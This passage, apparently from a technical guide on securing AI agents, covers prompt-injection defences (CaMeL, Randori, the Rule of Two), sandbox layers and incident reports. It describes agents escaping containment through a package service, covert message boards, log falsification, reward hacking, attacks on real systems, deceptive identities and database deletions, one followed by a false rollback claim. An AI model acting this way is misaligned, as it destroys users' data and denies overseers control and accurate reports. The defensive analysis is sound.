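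A hidden instruction in the complaint could not change the refund amount or add an email to a stranger, but it could get the quarantined model to answer "damage". Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the untrusted text influences which existing branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one.

### How CaMeL performed on AgentDojo

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. A later rerun found a much higher cost once the policies were on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each, and compared it with Randori, an agent they had built themselves:

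| System and model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

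The attack totals for CaMeL differ because some runs did not finish. Small differences in completion mean little with only 16 different tasks, but CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed.

The policies prevented few additional attacks because separating the two models had already stopped most of them. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in the program for that task. Only the other 47 tested whether the system could stop an attacker from using malicious data to misuse a planned action. A system can therefore score well overall on this benchmark even if its control of data is weak.

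With the policies off, the separation failed in one case where the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, so the attacker's text could select a tool call without adding a step to the program.

*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter or reword the input, because CaMeL generates programs that are usually longer than ordinary tool calls.

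### What the successors improved

Garby and colleagues designed Randori to fix errors in how CaMeL tracks labels. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition holds, and the condition is false, CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, although its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. They found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted. Information also leaked through the loop that retries failed programs, which runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels.

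Randori runs in a small programming language with label tracking, which Garby and colleagues proved correct using a proof checker. The agent first tests its program on simulated tools, where it can fix mistakes without reading any real data. It then runs the finished program on the real tools.

The privileged model can also "endorse" an untrusted value in advance so that the program can use it in a sensitive action. For example, a user might ask the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send the friend $50. Without endorsement, a strict policy would block the payment because the account number came from the web. Endorsement raised the number of banking tasks Randori completed from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and from 30 to 36 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus.

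Endorsement also made Randori's two failures possible. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill using the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The agent could have refused only by recognising from the request's meaning that it was suspicious. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer pay genuine bills this way.

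Peters-Gill and colleagues addressed a weakness that appears when several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. Each agent used CaMeL, but the notification agent treated the coordinator's whole message as a trusted request. Its privileged model therefore read a malicious instruction from the database that was still in the summary, and added an email to an outsider.

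Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter prevents any tool result from entering the instructions, and data keeps its labels when it passes from one agent to another. Its developers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

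On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so more capable models seem to lose less from planning in advance. But none of these tests used data policies, which halved CaMeL's completion rate on the banking tasks.

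CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the entire program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a simplified representation of its possible paths and uses an established verifier to search for a path that breaks a rule. If a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and returns the offending path so that the privileged model can add the approval.

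It can also enforce rules about what must eventually happen, such as requiring the agent to close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. However, because it simplifies loops, it can reject safe programs. It also leaves to CaMeL any rule that depends on an actual value, such as whether a particular recipient may read a message.

### Applying the Rule of Two to the refund agent

A developer can look for dangerous combinations of access before building anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to work without supervision only if it has no more than two of these properties within a session:

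- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants an agent to leak private data needs the agent to read untrusted text, have access to private data, and be able to write to untrusted recipients. The manager's inbox agent meets all three conditions, so Meta would require human approval or another reliable check. Alternatively, the shop could let the agent read messages only from trusted senders, keep private data out of its reach, or let it write only to trusted recipients.

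The refund agent fails the test even under the narrow policy from the previous section. It reads complaints, opens customer records, and sends emails and refunds, and an employee reviews only refunds above $200. The shop could remove one property in three ways:

- **Remove A.** Customers choose an order and a reason from menus instead of writing a message. This keeps out hidden instructions, but ordinary software could then do most of the agent's work.
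- **Remove B.** The agent loses access to customer records and the payment system, so it can explain the refund rules but cannot apply them.
- **Remove C.** An employee approves every refund and reply, which is far too many to review carefully.

A fourth option is to have a model without tools read the complaint and choose one of the four categories, and then have a fixed program decide whether to pay. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if this breaks the path from untrustworthy input to a harmful action. In this design, the path is much narrower but still exists, because a customer's text can influence the category, which can trigger a refund.

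The rule does not depend on the amount at stake, so the refund agent fails it with or without the $200 limit. An agent can also satisfy the rule and still do harm, as when one with only A and C sends abusive messages to strangers from the shop's address. The rule works better as a first screening than as a measure of risk, and Meta describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

### What each defence guarantees

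The defences depend on different assumptions and rule out different tasks:

| Defence | Guarantee | Assumptions | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injection | None; tests estimate how often attacks succeed | Real attacks resemble the tested ones | None by design, though the model may wrongly refuse some |
| CaMeL without data policies | Untrusted text cannot add a new action to the program | The request is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly | Tasks that need a new plan after reading the data |
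| CaMeL with data policies | Untrusted or private data also cannot reach actions that the policies forbid | The labels and policies are correct too | Tasks that need a forbidden flow, such as paying an account named only in an email |
| Rule of Two | No unsupervised session combines all three properties | The developer has classified every input, system and tool correctly | Unsupervised tasks that need all three |

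Training models to resist injected instructions leaves the most tasks possible, but its results are easy to overestimate. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues even without CaMeL, but on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 20.8 per cent of the time. A perfect score against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could do.

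The guarantees of information flow control cover attacks that nobody has tested, but only while its assumptions hold. The shop could easily mislabel data, for example by marking customer records as trusted because they are in its own database, even though customers typed the delivery notes in them. A proof that the interpreter handles labels correctly would not detect this mistake.

An attacker can also do harm through a data flow the policy allows. A supplier can give a false delivery date, and a customer can claim that an intact lamp arrived broken. Training the model to resist manipulation still helps, because it makes the model less likely to put a false value into a permitted action.

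CaMeL gives less protection against mistakes or misconduct by the privileged model. If that model mistakenly writes a refund of $4,000 into the program, the amount carries a trusted label because it did not come from outside data, so the payment limit would have to stop it. The labels would still help if the model tried to send private records to an outsider, because the records' labels would not list the outsider as a permitted reader.

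CaMeL also trusts the user. A manager who copies a supplier's text into her request may copy a hidden instruction with it, and the privileged model would treat that instruction as hers. An employee could also deliberately ask for a program that pays a friend. Permissions limit what the model can do in both cases, but within those limits the model has to refuse. Resisting injection and refusing a user's harmful request are separate abilities. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported, but it refused malicious requests least often of the models in Anthropic's agent tests.

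## Isolating agents, and how isolation failed in the Hugging Face incident

The shop's manager wants to know which lamps customers return most often. A third agent could find out by writing a short program and running it on last month's orders. The gateway and CaMeL's interpreter check tool calls, but this agent makes only one kind of tool call, to run a program. Once the program starts, it can read files, open network connections and launch other programs without making another tool call. The shop therefore has to run the program in a sandbox, which limits what any program inside can reach.

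The shop could instead ask the manager to approve every program before it runs, but approval fatigue makes this unreliable. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts. With a sandbox, most programs can run without a prompt because a harmful one can do little damage.

### What each layer of isolation assumes

A sandbox usually combines several layers. One is process restrictions, which the kernel enforces. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program must go through it to open a file or a network connection. The operator configures it to block certain requests from the agent's program and from every program it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, explains that checks in the harness are not enough because the harness can inspect a command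 before it runs but cannot monitor what the command does afterwards. If the harness forbids the command for deleting files but permits Python, the agent can write a Python program that deletes them. Both methods send the kernel a request to delete a file, which the kernel can block.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, network and running programs. Programs in one container normally cannot see those in another, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel. A program that exploits a serious flaw in the kernel may be able to take over the machine and every other container on it.

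A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape, the program needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. A hypervisor usually has far fewer places to attack than a full kernel. Virtual machines take longer to start than containers and use more memory. Security software on the host also cannot easily monitor activity inside them, so the operator has to collect records from within the virtual machine or from its network traffic.

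File limits let a program use only the files in a working folder. The shop would copy last month's orders into this folder, without customers' names and addresses. The agent could still do harm through a file that somebody later opens outside the sandbox, such as a spreadsheet containing a malicious macro.

Egress control usually relies on a proxy, a program that forwards outgoing requests to approved destinations and refuses the rest. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, under an account the agent cannot use, and the sandbox must have no other route to the network. Otherwise, a program that took over the sandbox could rewrite the list of approved destinations or bypass the proxy. The operator must also control name lookups, because the `ping` attack on Claude Code used one to send out a secret key. NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to trusted servers.

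| Layer | It fails if |
|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The rules omit a dangerous request, or the kernel has a flaw |
| Container | The shared kernel has a flaw that the program can use |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor has such a flaw |
| File limits | Something outside the sandbox runs or trusts a file the agent wrote |
| Egress proxy | The agent can change or avoid the proxy, or can misuse an approved destination |

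Several layers protect better than one, but they add less protection if the same flaw or mistake can defeat more than one of them.

### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

Programming agents often run with all the permissions of the developer who started them. NVIDIA's security testers consider the main threat to be hidden instructions in the material such an agent reads, including other people's code. They list three controls as mandatory:

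1. **Block network connections except to known-good destinations.** This stops the agent from sending out secrets and stops an attacker from controlling the machine remotely.
2. **Block writing to files outside the working folder.** Some files elsewhere run automatically, for example when the developer opens a command line. An agent that could edit one of them could get its own code to run outside the sandbox.
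3. **Block writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can contain instructions for later sessions and commands that run at start-up, often outside the sandbox. If the project is shared, everyone who copies it also gets the altered configuration.

NVIDIA lets a user approve an unusual network connection or a write to most files outside the folder, but not a write to configuration files, which the user must edit by hand. The reason resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's point that O'Hara might be able to change the list that keeps him out.

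NVIDIA recommends six further controls:

- Block reading files outside the working folder.
- Run the whole programming application in the sandbox, including the helper programs and start-up scripts it launches.
- Use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.
- Ask for approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, so that one approval does not cover later actions.
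- Supply secrets through a separate mechanism instead of leaving them where the agent can read them.
- Manage the sandbox's lifetime so that old code and secrets do not accumulate in it.

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one, because it chose its mandatory controls to block the simple attacks its testers had seen in practice. A company whose agents are skilled at finding software flaws has more reason to require one, and OpenAI did so for high-risk code after the Hugging Face incident.

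NVIDIA suggests applying the controls in tiers. The company using the agent sets some prohibitions that no user can override, such as a ban on access to critical system files. The agent can read and write freely in its working folder, apart from the configuration files, and the company grants exceptions for particular jobs. The system refuses everything else unless the user approves it. The guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated output, so none of these controls would stop the shop's agent from writing a false sales report.

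### Why a permitted service is part of the boundary

The reporting agent needs third-party software packages, for instance to draw charts, and the public registries that distribute them are on the internet. To avoid giving the agent internet access, the shop could run an internal package service that downloads packages and keeps copies, and make that service the only entry on the sandbox's list of approved destinations.

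But the package service can reach the internet, and it acts on requests from the sandbox. If the agent can get the service to fetch something other than a package, the service becomes another confused deputy, and the agent has internet access even though nobody has changed the sandbox's network rules.

A shared service can also connect agents that the operator meant to keep apart. Anything that one sandbox can write and another can read is a possible channel between them, so ten agents in separate sandboxes are not isolated from one another if they all use the same writable storage.

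The boundary therefore includes the sandbox, every service it can contact and everything those services can contact or store. For each service, the shop should ask what an agent could do if it took over that service. The shop could then give the package service its own egress rules and make the service's storage read-only for the sandboxes. A simpler solution is to install in advance the few packages the reporting agent needs and remove the agent's access to the package service.

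### How isolation failed at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran internally. Agents bypassed these controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

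The earlier warning signs are clear from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices some of this activity at around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the test run continues |
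| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has gained administrator access to the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to detect suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

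A credential shared across workloads contributed to the isolation failure. OpenAI had deliberately given many containers the same credential so that agents could install packages. The agents used it to build a message board inside the service, and they did not need to exploit any flaw to do so.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents had built another message board by 8 July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, this was possible because the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could leave messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Separate credentials would have made the agents easier to trace, but would not have isolated them while they shared storage.

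On 9 July, an agent that had gained control of the machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, even though another layer of security had already failed. The agent then got out through the package service, because the controls did not cover that service's own connection.

The response to the alert on 27 June was a human failure as well as a technical one. Responders correctly linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. This may be partly because traffic that looks like hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, but OpenAI gives no detailed account of their reasoning. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, 22 days after the alert and following Hugging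 Face's own disclosure.

OpenAI had another chance to prevent the intrusion when it found the compromised service on 5 July. Staff blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests two days later, but the service still connected the agents to the internet, and agents then found a different flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

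### What OpenAI changed

During its initial response, OpenAI removed the package service from the research containers altogether. It then announced broader changes, some of which were still in progress when it published the report:

- **Narrower egress.** Research systems may contact only a tightly controlled set of destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, though some may use a store of previously saved internet content.
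- **Virtual machines.** High-risk or untrusted code from models must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- **Two network layers.** One set of controls applies at the sandbox and a separate set at the surrounding group of computers. Further safeguards aim to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
- **A 30-minute rule.** If a severe alert reaches the safety, security and research teams and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

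The first three changes address the weaknesses in the old design. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still use. This matters because two network layers would add little protection if both allowed traffic to the same vulnerable service.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff would have been expected to pause the run on 27 June, because they had shown that the activity was real and so could not have shown that the alert was false. The rule could also have limited the damage on 19 July, when the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause after 30 minutes would have come about five hours earlier, before agents gained much of that day's access to OpenAI's own systems.

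However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, whereas the alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI was still developing criteria that would also cover security signals, and the rule will help with similar alerts only if those criteria include them. The rule also depends on people responding, although OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if they do not.

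OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the models often described their actions openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this assessment after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it does not say how many false alarms this monitoring would have raised.

### How a leaky environment can worsen a model's behaviour

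OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for going beyond the limits set for them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards success, which makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely. Reward hacking is earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent found it had far more control over the machine than intended, used this to change the time, and again received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the internal research model.

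An impossible task makes the problem worse because an agent can succeed only by cheating. Suppose 1,000 agents attempt a task with no legitimate solution, and ten of them look for a way out of the sandbox. If none of them escapes, all 1,000 fail and the grader rewards none. If two escape and find the answer, the grader rewards those two. Every rewarded attempt then involves leaving the sandbox, even though only 1 per cent of the agents tried to leave.

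A leak therefore adds harmful actions to R, the set of actions available to the agent, and training can then make a model more likely to take them. Because a leak can weaken both alignment and isolation, the two safeguards are less independent than they appear. A well-sealed training environment, by contrast, gives a model fewer chances to learn that breaking out is rewarded. Developers can also remove impossible tasks, although OpenAI says this is difficult at the scale of its training.

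OpenAI's explanation fits the order of events, but the timing alone does not show how much the rewards contributed. The agents that built the new message board on 8 July came from the internal research model, which OpenAI had partly trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and test the effect of removing parts of it. Such tests could show whether the model would have behaved differently without the rewarded examples.

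The difficulty of the tasks and the time allowed for them also affected the agents' behaviour. For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), no model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had longer to work on a task. Persistence is useful when a task can be solved, but an agent that keeps working on an impossible task has more time to look for a way around the rules.

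### What the production harness and prompt changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) reduced this rate, in the best case to under 1 per cent of the baseline, which used the simpler, more generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models during tests. The report attributes the result to the Codex harness in one place and the ChatGPT harness in another, so it is not entirely clear which one OpenAI tested.

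"Under 1 per cent of baseline" describes a relative reduction, not an absolute failure rate. If half of all runs compromised other systems under the test prompt, fewer than one in 200 would do so in the best production setting. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates.

A reduction of this size would be valuable and take little effort, but isolation would still be necessary. If 700 agents would have joined an attack under the test prompt, cutting that number to 1 per cent would still leave seven. One of them might find a way out and share it with the others. It is also unclear how well the result would hold for new models or tasks.

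OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which another model examines actions that require elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run. Together with the prompt experiment, this result suggests that the production safeguards would have made the incident less likely, and that OpenAI needed stronger isolation for tests without those safeguards.

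### Where METR agreed and disagreed

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

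METR agreed that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the package service allowed supposedly isolated agents to find each other. It cited an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's figure of 22 per cent counts only the tasks that no model had solved. It may be lower because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether an agent had used the intended method, so an agent could pass an "impossible" task by another route.

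The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Their instructions clearly told them to use only the intended flaw, but they put enormous effort into getting around this restriction. This failure of a clear instruction complicates OpenAI's finding about prompts, although the production prompt may work much better than the one in the test.

The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI was not running that check and would have accepted their answers. If METR is right, keeping the answers secret would not have removed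 the main reason for the attack.

METR and OpenAI also give different impressions of how far agents tampered with records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its collection, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result, though all the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts could both be true if the monitors use different records from those METR received. An operator can reduce this uncertainty by keeping some records outside the agent's reach, for example at the egress proxy.

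METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective or whether the remedies would work, so its agreement does not confirm OpenAI's findings about rewards or the production prompt. The researchers could not run the internal research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They found no evidence that it had misled them but could not rule this out.

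Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, argued in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Companies can strengthen their sandboxes, she argued, but agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for new flaws if their motivations stay the same. Her argument is strongest for agents that are good at hacking and have days to work. Better isolation is still useful, because each flaw engineers remove makes escape harder for the agents they run now.

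### Incidents with open internet access

Two other organisations disclosed incidents that summer in which agents attacked real systems without having to break through their isolation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that had internet access because of a misconfiguration. In the incident described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately allowed it.

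| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the testers intended | Packages only, through an internal service | No internet | Open internet |
| How agents reached the internet | They bypassed the controls | Testers had left it open by mistake | Testers had allowed it |
| How the testers found out | A security alert, after Hugging Face's disclosure | A review of old test records | An alert about unusual traffic |
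| Time from the earliest relevant activity to discovery | 11 days from the renewed internet access | About three months | About three days |

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left internet access on. Claude therefore had reason to think the systems it found were part of the exercise.

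A simple check might have prevented this. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox could try to contact several outside addresses, and the run would start only if every attempt failed. This check would catch an ordinary open connection, but it would not have found the flaws in OpenAI's package service. Anthropic says careful validation of internet access and real-time monitoring would both have helped reveal the problem sooner.

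The Claude models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions because the cases were few and involved different tasks.

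Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it called them a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a goal. Anthropic later acknowledged in an assessment that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. The revised view fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how Claude reached real systems but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising them.

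AISI's agents had more access than they needed. The testers had given them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

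Some of AISI's tasks were misconfigured, which made agents believe there was no permitted solution, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But some agents also went out of bounds when they had the information to solve the task properly. AISI had not explicitly told agents not to deceive people or misuse the open internet, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Agents also communicated across separate runs. One left instructions on the public software-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used, so GitHub served the same purpose as OpenAI's package service.

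AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but its monitoring was not designed to watch the tests as they ran. It now plans to require a specific justification for internet access, add finer network controls and monitor tests in real time. It also says good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". A reporting agent at the shop should get no internet access unless its work requires it, however well the model has behaved.

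AISI's virtual-machine sandbox worked, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. The agents could reach real people without breaking out, through the access they already had. A human maintainer reviewed the malicious code and refused to approve it, which kept it out of the public project.

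## Limiting, detecting and reversing harm from permitted actions

An agent can do a lot of damage without escaping its sandbox or exceeding its permissions. The refund agent's policy lets it pay up to $200 on each of 2,000 tickets a day, so a bad model update could cost the shop $400,000 a day in refunds that pass every check. Production engineers face the same problem with ordinary software, because a faulty release also has valid access. They limit how many people a mistake can affect, how fast it does harm and how long it lasts, and they keep a way to undo it. Several of these controls were missing when programming agents deleted the databases of two small companies.

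### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its live database on Friday 24 April. Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

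The agent found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway's API. In nine seconds, the request deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups stored in that volume.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane complained that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens, but Abdelwahab says they could already limit one to a single project or environment. Limiting the token to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. Crane's complaint was still partly justified, because Abdelwahab does not mention any token that can only manage domains.

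Delayed deletion would have reduced the loss most, and Railway already offered it in its web dashboard. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and let the customer cancel, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. This had already affected at least one other customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now applied to the API as well.

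Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, then spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from confirming that a usable backup existed and finding someone who could restore it.

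### Replit, July 2025

The programming agent of Replit, an online development service, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin had spent nine days making with it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody is supposed to change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

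The agent could delete live data because Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which SaaStr had not realised. Separate databases would have confined the damage to test data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by separating them automatically, improving its rollback system, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a code freeze. Replit's documentation now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy, which prevents the same deletion whatever the agent concludes or is told.

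The agent told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback feature covers database changes. Lemkin tried it and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Fortune says he recovered the data manually, which may mean that he started the rollback himself.

### What the agents said about their own actions

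When asked to explain the deletion, PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane called a confession, may be correct, but it is not a record of what caused the action. The model generated it like any other text, from the conversation, which by then included the news that it had deleted a database.

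| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A single request with an account-wide token deleted PocketOS's volume | Crane and Railway agree |
| PocketOS's agent had instructions against destructive commands | Crane's account of the project's rules and Cursor's |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's later explanation |
| Replit's agent deleted live data while working on development | Lemkin and Replit's chief executive agree |
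| It "panicked" when database queries returned nothing | SaaStr's account, which gives no independent evidence of the agent's state |
| Nobody could roll back Replit's database | The agent's statement, which was false |

SaaStr describes the agent's false statement about the rollback as deception. It also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance would explain the statement equally well. Whichever explanation was right, Lemkin had to check the claim himself to recover his data.

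### Delayed deletion and backups

With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, the system hides an item at first and destroys it only after a waiting period. It would have turned PocketOS's loss into a short outage, but it can fail in several ways:

- **A second route skips the delay.** Railway's API did this. Google's guidelines for API designers also allow a service to offer an "expunge" command, which destroys an item immediately. An agent with permission to use that command has no waiting period. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes a stricter design in which nobody can shorten the period once it has started.
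- **The delay covers the container but not its contents.** One Railway customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for help after a command removed data inside a database. The volume still existed, so a delay on deleting volumes could not help.
- **The delay looks like a fault.** Another customer, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw volumes still listed after deleting them and kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful command.
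- **Nobody notices in time.** A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends before staff return on Monday.

A two-step deletion requires a second decision before anything is deleted. Crane suggested making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing a name would prevent some slips, but an agent can type it too. Approval through a separate channel works only if the agent cannot use that channel, so an email confirmation would not stop an agent that can read the inbox.

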